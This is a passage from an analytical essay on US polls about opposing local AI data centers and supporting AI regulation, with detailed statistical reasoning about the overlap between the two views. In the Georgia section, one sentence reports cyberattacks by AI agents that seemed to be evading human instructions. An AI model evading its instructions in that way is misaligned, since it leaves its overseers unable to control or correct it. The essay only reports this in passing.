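Studying supporters of data centers can also show whether attitudes to AI matter. In July 2026, the UVA National Security Institute surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,991 adults to find out who wants data centers. It analyzed all of its demographic variables and which version of the survey each person received, and found four patterns among supporters.

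The institute's public summary doesn't name the four patterns or mention attitudes to AI among the variables it analyzed. Demographic traits such as age and income can show who supporters are, but not whether they support data centers because they like AI. The sample of supporters was also probably small. Fewer than one in five adults supported a local data center in the institute's June survey, and the same share in July would give fewer than 400 people and a margin of error of about ±5 points. Searching through many traits also produces some false leads, because at the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in 20 traits unrelated to support will appear related to it by chance.

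The June survey gives a slightly better idea of what supporters think. When the University of Virginia asked people to explain their view, supporters most often used the words "jobs", "community" and "future". The first two are about the local area. "Future" may refer to AI, but it could just as easily refer to the town.

The same survey asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million and some refused any amount. Many people would apparently accept a data center if they were paid enough, as we would expect if they were mainly worried about local burdens. However, someone who dislikes AI could also take the money, since blocking one data center would do almost nothing to slow AI.

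### Objections that don't depend on distance

Distance matters to some people. In Public First's August survey, at least a quarter of people who opposed a local data center had no objection to AI data centers elsewhere in the country. The rest may well have had broader objections, since few people would welcome a data center next door but oppose them everywhere else.

Broader objections to data centers are not necessarily about AI. In Milltown's survey, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills, 59% objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, and about half were concerned about the local environment. People far from a site may also worry about bills, and regulators could address that complaint by making data centers pay more for power.

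The complaint about corporate gains has more to do with AI but doesn't imply that people want AI regulated. Bove notes that politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump have backed some form of public fund to share AI's profits. Voters who expected a check from such a fund might want AI companies to grow faster. At least 26% of voters (67 + 59 − 100) named both bills and corporate gains, and they could all oppose safety rules for AI models without contradicting themselves.

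Some opponents of data centers want to stop AI. Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over projects, told Fortune that some people now fight data centers far from home because "what they oppose is AI". He is well placed to observe organized campaigns, which delayed or blocked at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. But people who join campaigns usually hold stronger and more developed views than people who answer a poll. Milltown's published results include a question about pausing construction but none about rules for AI itself, so they can't show how many of the 34% who opposed a data center near home agree with the campaigners Vila describes.

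## Texas, Georgia and Virginia: party, place and views of AI

Most Democrats, independents and Republicans oppose a data center near their homes, but Democrats object more often and more strongly. In March, Gallup found that 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans were opposed. The parties differed more on strong opposition, which was 56% among Democrats, 48% among independents and 39% among Republicans.

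Republicans' views may also depend on where they live. In February, Heatmap found net support of −20 among rural Republicans and −8 among Republicans in cities and suburbs. The gap was far smaller among Democrats and independents. Penney, the historian of nuclear power, told Heatmap that city people are used to constant change, while "if you're in a rural place, any change stands out." But a sample of 2,091 voters doesn't contain many rural Republicans. If it had 250 of them and 500 other Republicans, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±14 points, so the 12-point gap could be due to chance.

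By August, Heatmap's figures for urban, suburban and rural areas were within five points of each other, and Caltech's researchers found little difference between regions of the country. Polls in Texas and Georgia show wider divides. Pollsters in both states also asked the same voters about AI.

### Texas: who opposes data centers and who worries about AI

The Texas Politics Project, a research group at the University of Texas, polls the state's registered voters several times a year. For its June 2026 poll, YouGov surveyed 1,200 people from its opt-in panel between June 5 and 12, with a margin of error of about ±3.5 points after weighting. YouGov asked, "do you support or oppose the construction of a data center in your community?", without mentioning AI in the question. It also asked whether AI would have a positive, negative or no impact on the economy. The figures below come from the project's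 *June 2026 Texas Statewide Survey Crosstabs* (2026).

| Group | Support data center | Oppose data center | AI will help economy | AI will hurt economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 29% | 56% | 29% | 49% |
| Democrats | 15% | 71% | 21% | 61% |
| Independents | 17% | 62% | 15% | 47% |
| Republicans | 42% | 44% | 38% | 40% |
| Men | 37% | 50% | 37% | 40% |
| Women | 21% | 62% | 22% | 57% |
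| Urban | 36% | 45% | 40% | 36% |
| Suburban | 25% | 60% | 26% | 54% |
| Rural | 22% | 62% | 19% | 55% |
| Aged 18–29 | 39% | 51% | 50% | 38% |
| Aged 30–44 | 33% | 51% | 38% | 39% |
| Aged 45–64 | 24% | 59% | 21% | 55% |
| Aged 65 and over | 20% | 62% | 18% | 58% |

Republicans were evenly split overall, but men supported a local data center by 52% to 38%, while women opposed one by 50% to 31%. Among Democrats, majorities of both men (64%) and women (76%) were opposed.

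Rural Texans were much more opposed to data centers than urban Texans, even though rural areas vote Republican and Republicans were the least opposed party. In June, rural voters preferred the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, to his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, by 55% to 31%, while urban voters were almost evenly split. If Abbott's voters had opposed data centers at the Republican rate, Hinojosa's at the Democratic rate and everyone else at the independent rate, opposition would have been about 55% in rural areas and 58% in cities. It was actually 62% and 45%, so the difference between rural and urban voters with the same politics must be even larger than the 17 points in the table.

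A likely reason is that rural voters have more cause to expect a data center. Large sites need cheap, open land, which is scarce in a city, so a data center "in your community" is a more realistic prospect for a rancher than for someone in central Houston. Rural voters were also more likely to have heard "a lot" about data centers in Texas (49% in June, compared with 36% of urban voters).

### Henson's argument that the two attitudes align

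James Henson, who co-directs the poll, concludes in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (2026) that skepticism about AI "is likely feeding opposition" to data centers among people with little or no direct experience of them. He points out that the groups most opposed to data centers are also the most pessimistic about what AI will do to the economy, and that Texans objected much less when companies were building data centers for cloud computing and cryptocurrency. He acknowledges that the June poll didn't ask opponents for their reasons.

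The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI changed the size and number of data centers as well as their purpose, and electricity bills became a political issue during the same years. Texans might have objected just as much if a building boom of this size had been for cloud storage.

However, the groups that support data centers more also tend to be more optimistic about AI's effect on the economy. Across the 12 groups in the table, net support for data centers (support minus opposition) and net optimism about AI (the share who expect it to help the economy minus the share who expect it to hurt) have a correlation of about 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

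But this correlation is between groups, and Henson's explanation is about individuals. Rural voters can be more opposed to data centers and more pessimistic about AI than urban voters even if the rural opponents and the rural pessimists are mostly different people. Inferring individuals' views from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

A hypothetical example with 100 rural and 100 urban voters shows how badly the inference can fail. Among the rural voters, 60 oppose a data center and 60 expect AI to hurt the economy. Among the urban voters, both numbers are 40. The two numbers are equal within each group, but they are consistent with all three rows of this table.

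| Overlap between the two views | Rural voters with both | Urban voters with both | Pessimists among opponents | Pessimists among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60 | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| What chance would produce in each place | 36 | 16 | 52% | 48% |
| As small as possible | 20 | 0 | 20% | 80% |

In the top row, pessimism about AI predicts opposition perfectly. In the middle row, the two views are unrelated within each place, but opponents are slightly more pessimistic than everyone else overall, because both views are more common in rural areas. In the bottom row, opponents are far less pessimistic than everyone else.

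The actual Texas figures allow nearly as wide a range of overlap. Among Democrats, 71% opposed a data center and 61% expected AI to hurt the economy, so at least 32% of Democrats (71 + 61 − 100), or 45% of Democratic opponents, held both views. Among Republicans, the figures were 44% and 40%, so anywhere from none to about 90% of Republican opponents could have expected AI to hurt the economy.

Henson may still be right about individuals. The other surveys that linked people's opinion of AI to their opinion of data centers, by Navigator Research and Public First, found an association, and it would be odd if Texas had none. YouGov asked the same people both questions, so the Texas Politics Project could check by cross-tabulating the answers. The question order might exaggerate the result, because in the published numbering the data center question comes straight after eight items about AI's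 effects on the economy and on respondents' own lives, which would have put AI in people's minds.

### What hopeful voters think of data centers

Young Texans are a useful test of Henson's argument because they are the most hopeful about AI. Half of voters aged 18–29 expected it to help the economy and 38% expected it to hurt. More also expected AI to improve their career prospects (41%) than to damage them (29%). Yet 51% opposed a data center and 39% favored one, when most should have been in favor if opinions of AI largely determined opinions of data centers. At least a quarter of these opponents, or 13% of young voters (51 − 38), did not expect AI to hurt the economy.

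The sample probably included only about 200 people under 30, so each of these percentages could be off by seven points or more, and young Texans may be evenly divided on data centers. But urban voters, a larger group, showed the same pattern. They were slightly optimistic about AI and the economy (40% to 36%) and opposed to a local data center (45% to 36%).

Young and urban Texans were less opposed than older and rural ones, as Henson's argument predicts. The age pattern may not hold elsewhere, since a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found opposition highest among adults under 30, at 70%.

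Groups with nearly the same opinion of AI also differed on data centers. Republicans, men and voters aged 30–44 were each almost evenly divided on whether AI would help or hurt the economy, but their net support for a local data center was −2, −13 and −18, respectively. Although these groups overlap and the margins of error are wide, the differences suggest that support for data centers depends on more than opinions of AI.

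Most Texans did not expect AI to do them much harm personally. Only 26% thought it would hurt their own finances, while 56% opposed a data center, so at least 30% of voters opposed one without expecting AI to hurt them financially. More voters expected AI to improve their leisure time and physical health than to worsen them. But when the Texas Politics Project asked in October about AI's impact on humanity, 52% said it would be negative. How closely data center opponents resemble AI pessimists may therefore depend on which question pollsters ask about AI.

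The relationship Henson proposes could also run in the opposite direction, with fights over proposed data centers leading some rural voters to dislike AI. Greater exposure to AI news can't explain why rural voters were more pessimistic about AI, because about 60% of voters in every type of area had heard a lot about it. But rural voters had heard more about data centers.

### Good for jobs, bad for water

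The Texas Politics Project (2026) repeated both questions with another 1,200 voters between August 5 and 13. It found 57% opposed to a local data center and 30% in favor, almost the same as in June. Republicans remained split, with 45% in favor and 43% opposed, while 75% of Democrats were opposed. The share expecting AI to hurt the economy fell from 49% to 46%, too small a change to mean much.

Texas Republicans' net support of +2 is 45 points higher than the −43 Heatmap found among Republicans nationally in the same month. Texas Republicans may be unusually favorable, but Heatmap also found much higher opposition overall than most pollsters did. Comparing the two parties within one poll is more reliable than comparing Republicans across polls.

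In August, YouGov also asked what effect "building more data centers" would have in 13 areas. On balance, Texans expected good effects on access to new technology (52% positive, 17% negative), local employment (49% and 24%) and local tax revenue (42% and 26%). They expected bad effects on the natural environment nearby (61% negative), the water supply (57%), local energy bills (56%), the reliability of the electric grid (56%) and the quality of life nearby (55%). Democrats, independents and Republicans each expected bad effects on balance in all five of these areas.

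Republicans expected the same burdens as Democrats but were evenly divided about building data centers. They were also more likely than Democrats to expect benefits, and on balance they expected a positive effect in eight of the 13 areas, while Democrats did in only one. This fits Ansolabehere's account that people weigh a data center like any other industrial site, although party loyalty could also have influenced what people said they expected.

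The August answers also show that some Texans separate data centers from AI. More voters thought AI would hurt the economy than help it (46% to 32%), but more thought additional data centers would help the US economy than hurt it (42% to 35%). At least 11% of voters (46 − 35) therefore expected harm from AI but not from data centers. The rest may have treated the two alike, so this doesn't refute Henson, but a dislike of AI evidently doesn't carry over to every judgment about data centers.

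### Georgia: regulation and construction in one poll

People can be pessimistic about AI without wanting it regulated. An Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll came closer to measuring support for regulation. Interviewers from the University of Georgia phoned 1,000 likely voters between October 7 and 15, with a margin of error of ±3.1 points. To count as likely voters, people had to have voted in at least one of three recent elections and expect to vote again (Sabetai and Minshew, 2026, *Georgia voters share thoughts on race for governor, US Senate and issues*). The poll therefore left out most first-time voters, many of whom are young.

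In *AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026), nearly seven in ten voters said the US government should do more to regulate the use of AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. On a separate question, 61% opposed building more data centers for AI in Georgia.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| Oppose more data centers in Georgia | 79% | 47% | 32 points |

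The parties agreed more on regulating AI than on data centers because Republicans were 14 points more likely to want AI regulated than to oppose data centers, while Democrats were nearly as likely to do one as the other.

The question's wording probably explains part of that. The alternative to government regulation was to let AI companies regulate themselves, which many people would reject for any industry. The question also didn't specify a rule, so voters could agree without giving anything up. Julie Durham, a Republican from Toccoa who uses ChatGPT often, told Donastorg that both the government and the companies should be accountable. She was worried about where her personal information goes, so a privacy law might satisfy her.

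Opposing all further data centers is a stricter position than wanting them regulated. Someone who wants data centers to pay for their own power and use less water may still want some built. Michael Fleming, a lifelong Democrat from Douglasville, supports them as long as the government regulates them. If the Journal-Constitution had asked whether the government should do more to regulate data centers, Republicans' answers on data centers and AI might have been much closer.

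Party politics may also matter, since Georgia Republicans who followed their party's leaders had several reasons not to oppose data centers outright. *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia's data center future* (Bluestein, 2026) describes how the Republican governor spent his last year in office defending data centers and billions of dollars in tax breaks for them. In the race to succeed him, the Democrat, Keisha Lance Bottoms, called for a statewide pause on construction, while the Republican, Rick Jackson, wanted guardrails and local decisions.

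But voters don't seem to follow their leaders very closely. In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which, he said, the companies would "self-police". A few weeks later, 61% of Georgia Republicans wanted the government to do more. Republican officials in Texas were slowing data center development by the summer, while Kemp was defending it in Georgia, yet Republican opposition was about the same in both states. The polls asked different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), Republican officials in Texas were already scrutinizing the technology industry more closely when the June results came out, so voters there had some time to notice before the August poll.

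### How many Georgians hold both views

Since the same voters answered both questions, the party figures limit how small or large the overlap could be. At least 61% of Democrats (79 + 82 − 100) both opposed more data centers and wanted more regulation of AI, which is at least 77% of Democratic opponents of data centers. Among Republicans, the overlap could be anywhere from 8%, or about one in six opponents, to 47%, or all of them.

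Support for regulation also extended beyond opponents of data centers. At least 14% of Republicans (61 − 47), or nearly a quarter of those who favored regulation, wanted the government to do more about AI but didn't oppose more data centers. A campaign for AI rules that recruited only opponents of data centers would miss them.

A link between opposing local data centers and wanting more AI regulation could be a by-product of party. If an electorate had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who answered as Georgia's did, and the two views were unrelated within each party, 74% of data center opponents would want more AI regulation, compared with 67% of everyone else. That seven-point gap would exist only because Democrats are overrepresented among the opponents. To rule this out, pollsters would have to compare opponents with other people in the same party.

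The reasons people gave offer little sign of a direct link between opposing data centers and supporting AI regulation. Georgians who opposed more data centers most often cited the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use. Respondents knew from the question that the data centers were for AI, so they could easily have objected to AI itself. They may have had other fears in mind when they answered the regulation question. Donastorg mentions that several prominent companies had recently disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents that seemed to be evading human instructions.

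### Virginia: from welcome to discomfort in three years

The Texas and Georgia polls cover a few months of 2026, but in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School asked the same question three years apart. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reports that the share of voters who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in March 2026.

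The pollsters questioned 1,101 registered voters, drawn at random from a statewide voter database, between March 26 and 31. More than three quarters spoke to an interviewer by phone, and the rest answered online after a text message. The margin of error was ±3.4 points, so chance can't explain the 34-point fall. The poll asked whether people were "comfortable", which is a weaker test than "support" because a person can be comfortable with a building without wanting it. Many of the 69% in 2023 may just not have minded, and people with weak opinions change them more easily.

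Comfort with data centers fell throughout Virginia, including in areas far from the cluster outside Washington. This supports Milltown's view that distance isn't the main factor, but it doesn't show that AI is. In the 2026 poll, 57% of voters thought data centers were negatively affecting home energy bills, and 59% thought they were harming the local environment.

As in Texas, voters acknowledged the economic benefits but still didn't want a data center. Most (56%) thought data centers were good for job growth, but support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% in 2023 to 37%. In addition, 67% wanted to end the state's existing sales-tax exemption.

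Loudoun County, in the middle of the northern cluster, has gained the most revenue. In the poll, 51% of its voters said data centers had a positive effect on local government funding, but only 25% said the same of property tax rates, even though the county had cut property taxes by 30% over the past decade. Terry Clower, a public policy professor at George Mason, was surprised and blamed the technology companies' poor messaging. Some residents may have been thinking of their tax bills, which go up if home values rise faster than the tax rate falls. The Loudoun figures come from only 160 interviews, so they could easily be eight points off.

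Comfort with a local data center fell most among Virginia's Democrats, by 44 points, from 72% in 2023 to 28%. If Democrats are between a third and two fifths of the state's voters, comfort among everyone else fell by about 28 points, from roughly 67% to 39%. Democrats went from slightly more comfortable than other voters to clearly less comfortable.

The party gap is therefore recent, at least in Virginia, and it could change again. Trump's promotion of data centers, rising electricity bills and the spread of AI may each have contributed to it. In 2023, data center opponents in Virginia did not lean Democratic. If Democrats already favored AI regulation more than Republicans did, party alone would have made opponents slightly less likely than other Virginians to want such regulation.

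## Annenberg: rising opposition and unchanged demand for AI regulation

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides the best national evidence on whether opposition to data centers and demand for AI regulation rise together. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. The changes in demand for regulation and in expectations of AI were small enough that chance could explain them.

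The institute surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. The margin of error was ±3.5 points each time. Respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, and 1,241 of them answered both surveys.

Respondents said whether they would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area", or neither. The question didn't mention AI. They also said whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and whether they expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be positive, negative or an equal mix of both.

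| Answer | Spring | Summer | Change among people interviewed twice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
| Support new data centers in their area | 21% | 14% | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8% | 8% | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
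| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |

The ranges in parentheses allow for chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, calls the 68% "unchanged from the spring", meaning that the difference from the spring figure of 65% isn't statistically significant. The range for people interviewed twice only just includes zero, so demand for regulation may well have risen by a few points. But it almost certainly rose less than opposition did, because the two ranges don't overlap.

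Annenberg interviewed the same people twice, so the rise in opposition in its panel came from people who changed their answers. In Heatmap's series, opposition may also have appeared to rise because opponents became more likely to answer the pollster's text message.

The summer survey's questions may have made respondents more pessimistic about AI. In spring, respondents judged AI's likely effect on seven areas, including medical research, the only one where more people expected good than harm. The summer list had six areas, such as jobs, privacy and children's safety, and more people expected harm than good in all of them. If the interviews followed the published numbering, these items came just before the questions on regulation and data centers. A more negative list could have increased opposition to data centers, but it should also have increased demand for regulation, which hardly changed.

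### Party figures for both questions

| Group | Oppose data center, spring | Oppose data center, summer | Too little regulation, spring | Too little regulation, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 53% | 58% |

Opposition rose most among Republicans, from well under half to a majority. It rose almost as much among Democrats, 54% of whom were strongly opposed by the summer, up from 37%. The figures for independents are based on about 160 people and could be off by ten points. Any changes in demand for regulation could be due to chance.

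The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reported in the spring that 72% of independents wanted more regulation. The institute later changed how it sorted people into parties, which raised the number of independents in the spring sample from 115 to 162 and lowered the share wanting more regulation to 61%. The table uses the later method for both surveys, so it does not show the apparent drop from 72% to 61% between the institute's two press releases.

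In the summer, Republicans were only four points more likely to want AI regulated than to oppose a local data center, compared with 14 points in Georgia's October poll, which asked about building more data centers anywhere in the state. Adults aged 65 and over were the least opposed to a local data center (57%), but they were more likely to want AI regulated (70%) than people aged 30–49 (64%).

### People who use AI

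In the summer figures, people who often use AI expect it to do less harm to the country, but they are about as opposed to a local data center as people who never use it.

| AI use in the past month | Expect negative impact on the US | Oppose local data center | Strongly oppose | Too little regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% | 51% | 71% |
| Once to a few times | 40% | 60% | 44% | 70% |
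| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 60% | 41% | 63% |

The difference in expectations remained when the Annenberg Public Policy Center accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When it compared using AI with hearing about it, only use was associated with a less negative outlook. How much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed a data center in the summer. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, concludes that the optimism of heavy users "has clear limits".

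This differs from Caltech's finding that chatbot users were more supportive of local data centers, and from the wide gap between AI users and nonusers that Reach3 found near existing and proposed sites. Annenberg's figures do point in the same direction, with 17% support among heavy users and 11% among nonusers. Nonusers were also ten percentage points more likely to be strongly opposed, a borderline statistically significant difference.

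The small gap in total opposition is also weaker evidence than it looks against a link between opinions of AI and opinions of data centers. Suppose that people who expect AI to harm the country are 30 points more likely than others to oppose a local data center. Nonusers are 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect harm, so their opposition would be about 7.5 points higher (25% of 30). The measured gap was four points, with a margin of error of about ±10. A comparison of users and nonusers could therefore miss a fairly strong link between pessimism about AI and opposition to data centers.

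### What 61% and 68% allow

Based on the summer totals, between 29% and 61% of adults could both oppose a local data center and support AI regulation. If the two views were unrelated, about 41% would hold both (61% of 68%). The table shows what each case implies for opponents and for the other 39% of adults, who either support a local data center or take no side.

| Overlap | Hold both views | Only oppose data center | Only want more regulation | Hold neither | Opponents who want more regulation | Everyone else who wants more regulation |
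|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 29% | 32% | 39% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| What chance would produce | 41% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 68% | 68% |
| As large as possible | 61% | 0% | 7% | 32% | 100% | 18% |

Opponents could therefore be much less likely than everyone else to want AI regulated, equally likely, or much more likely. The correlation between the two views could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.86, though neither extreme is believable. The smallest overlap, for example, would require everyone who doesn't oppose a local data center to want more regulation.

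A small change in the overlap makes a big difference to the comparison. If $b$ is the percentage of adults who hold both views, then

$$\text{opponents who want more} = \frac{b}{61} \qquad \text{others who want more} = \frac{68-b}{39}$$

If 46% of respondents both opposed local data centers and wanted more AI regulation, only five points more than expected by chance, then 75% of opponents and 56% of everyone else would want more regulation. A campaign would reasonably treat that 19-point gap as a strong link, but the published totals are equally consistent with no gap.

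Breaking the totals down by party, age or AI use doesn't narrow the range of possible overlap. In every group that Annenberg reports for the summer, the two percentages add up to more than 100, and more people want regulation than oppose a data center. The smallest possible overlaps in the groups therefore average out to the same 29%, and the largest to the same 61%, apart from rounding.

As in Georgia, party affiliation alone would produce a small association between opposing local data centers and wanting more AI regulation. If the two views were unrelated within each party, and party shares matched Annenberg's sample, about 70% of opponents and 67% of everyone else would want more regulation.

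### Why steady demand doesn't rule out a link

Annenberg found that opposition to data centers rose while demand for AI regulation barely changed, which counts against the idea that a single shift in public mood raised both. Fights over particular projects are a plausible cause of the growing opposition. By August, people were protesting against data centers in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

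Over a longer period, opinions of AI did get worse. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of AI in Navigator Research's polls rose from 41% in December 2025 to 51% in September 2026, while opposition to a local data center rose from 32% to 58%. Navigator's polls cover nine months instead of four, and they ask how people feel about AI now, which can change even if their forecast for the next decade doesn't. Even so, opposition to data centers rose by 26 points and dislike of AI by only 10, so growing dislike of AI is unlikely to explain most of the increase in opposition.

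The share of adults who want more AI regulation can stay the same even as the link between that view and opposition to local data centers grows stronger. Suppose the two views were unrelated in the spring, when 49% of adults opposed local data centers and 65% wanted more regulation, so that 32% held both views. Suppose also that another 12% of adults then turned against local data centers and nobody changed their mind about regulation. If all the new opponents already wanted more regulation, 44% of adults would now hold both views, and 72% of opponents would want more regulation, compared with 54% of everyone else. If none of the new opponents wanted it, those figures would be 52% of opponents and 85% of everyone else. Overall demand for regulation stays at 65% in both cases, but the association goes from zero to clearly positive in the first and clearly negative in the second.

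Steady totals also don't rule out a causal effect. Suppose that turning against a local data center made people 20 percentage points more likely to want AI regulated. Opposition rose by 12 points, so total demand would rise by only 2.4 points. It actually rose by 2.5 points, from 65.4% to 67.9%, but that doesn't show the effect exists, because other things could have caused the increase. Only a very large effect, more than about 50 points, would clearly have shown up in the total.

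The regulation question also doesn't measure how strongly people want more regulation. Someone who mildly favored stricter rules in March and thought them urgent in July would have answered "too little" both times. The data center question does separate strong from mild opposition, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%.

The institute could learn much more from the people it interviewed twice. It could take everyone who did not oppose a local data center in the spring and compare those who opposed one by the summer with those who still didn't. If the new opponents were also more likely to have switched to wanting AI regulated, the two opinions would be changing together in the same people, although a new distrust of technology companies could still have caused both changes.

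Some of the switching will be noise, because people who answer carelessly can look as if they have changed their minds. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.55 for data centers, compared with 0.64 for their expectations of AI. Part of that difference is real change, since opinion of data centers moved so much. Careless answers also make any association between two opinions look weaker than it is.

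### A possible link through pessimism about AI

The May edition of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does break down demand for regulation by another opinion, the impact that spring respondents expected AI to have on the country.

| Expected impact of AI | Respondents | Too little regulation | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
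| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

Demand for regulation rises steadily with pessimism about AI, but nearly half of the people who wanted more regulation did not expect AI's overall impact to be negative.

Pessimism about AI is also correlated with opposition to data centers. In Navigator Research's December poll, 49% of voters viewed AI favorably, and 21% of that group opposed a local data center. This implies that about 43% of the other voters opposed one.

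These results don't show that data center opponents are more likely than other people to want AI regulated. Pessimists are more likely to hold each view, but two positive correlations guarantee a third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Here the correlations are roughly 0.28 and 0.23, and their squares add up to 0.13.

A positive link is still the most reasonable guess. In Navigator's poll, people who expected AI to do harm were 22 points more opposed to a local data center than others were. If the same were true of Annenberg's spring respondents, and nothing else connected opposition with demand for regulation, about 68% of opponents and 63% of everyone else would want more regulation. Pessimism about AI alone would therefore not make opponents much more likely than others to want more regulation, but the real gap could be much bigger if, for instance, distrust of large companies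 also leads people both to oppose data centers and to want regulation.

The regulation they want may also have little to do with data centers or frontier AI. In the summer survey, 69% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Data center disputes mostly take place in town halls and state capitals, but in the spring survey only 15% of adults wanted the states to take the lead in regulating AI, while 52% preferred the federal government and 33% weren't sure.

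### The missing cross-tabulation

No pollster appears to have published a table showing how opposition to local data centers overlaps with support for slowing, testing or regulating AI. Annenberg and Navigator Research each asked its respondents about both data centers and AI regulation, so either could produce such a table from its existing data.

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28 about the pace of AI development, a question close to whether AI should be slowed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing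 too fast*). Labow's summary has no results on data centers.

Even if paired with a data center question, the pace question would be an imperfect measure of support for slowing AI. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown for fear that China would get ahead, which is President Trump's argument against slowing down.

AP-NORC's figures offer only limited support for Annenberg's finding that broad opinion of AI held steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% seven months later. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share was 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's. The share may therefore have held steady or fallen, depending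 on how Pew's unsure respondents would have answered if pressed.

AP-NORC also found that about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If 80% of adults think so and 61% oppose a local data center, at least 41% must hold both views. A campaign could truthfully say that at least two thirds of data center opponents (41 of 61) want AI kept under human control. But that would be true even if opponents were less likely than everyone else to want it. The more popular a policy is, the less its support among data center opponents shows about them, unless the pollster also reports its support among other people.

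Other polls asked about data centers and opinions of AI but not about AI rules. In another AP-NORC poll, conducted with the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). Someone concerned about AI's environmental impact might want cleaner power for data centers and have no view on safety tests.

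In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and about two thirds opposed building more data centers in the country. These figures imply that at least about a quarter of adults hold both views. One third of respondents saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. This group may be the most likely to want frontier AI slowed, so it would be useful to compare their views of local data centers with everyone else's.

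Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School Poll, told Wisconsin Public Radio that "a really strong doubt about artificial intelligence" lies behind the public's skepticism of data centers. In his national poll in April, 70% of respondents said AI was bad for society, and majorities in both parties thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. He may be right, but separate majorities on the two questions can't show that doubt about AI causes the skepticism of data centers.

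The table needed would have one row each for people who strongly oppose a local data center, somewhat oppose one, take no side, and support one. The columns would show what share of each group backs specific frontier AI measures, such as mandatory testing or a deliberate slowdown. Another column could cover a general question like Annenberg's, to show whether people who want regulation in general also support particular rules. Half of the respondents should get the AI questions first and the other half the data center question first, because people may try to make their second answer fit their first.

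The pollster should also publish the table separately for each party, because the parties' views can diverge quickly. In Wisconsin, 56% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought in October 2025 that the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. By August 2026 the figures were 94% and 64%, according to Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026). As that gap widens, party alone could explain more of any link between opposition to data centers and support for AI regulation.

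Annenberg's existing sample could reveal a strong link but not a weak one. With 1,320 respondents and weights like Annenberg's, the margin of error on the gap between opponents and everyone else would be about ±7 points. That is small enough to detect a 19-point gap, but not the five-point gap that pessimism about AI might produce. The margin would be about ±9 points among Democrats and ±11 among Republicans, and halving those margins would take a sample of more than 5,000.

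## AI Policy Institute: local data centers with AI safety rules attached

Annenberg asked about local data centers and AI regulation in separate questions. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls Americans on advanced AI, combined the two. Without AI-specific rules, 57% of voters said they would keep a data center out of their community and 21% would allow it. With safety rules for the AI systems inside, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it.

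If the safety rules themselves caused that 19-point fall, many opponents of local data centers must care about AI, and a campaign for AI regulation could expect to find supporters among them. But voters might have welcomed any condition that made the data center sound better.

### Three choices for the same voters

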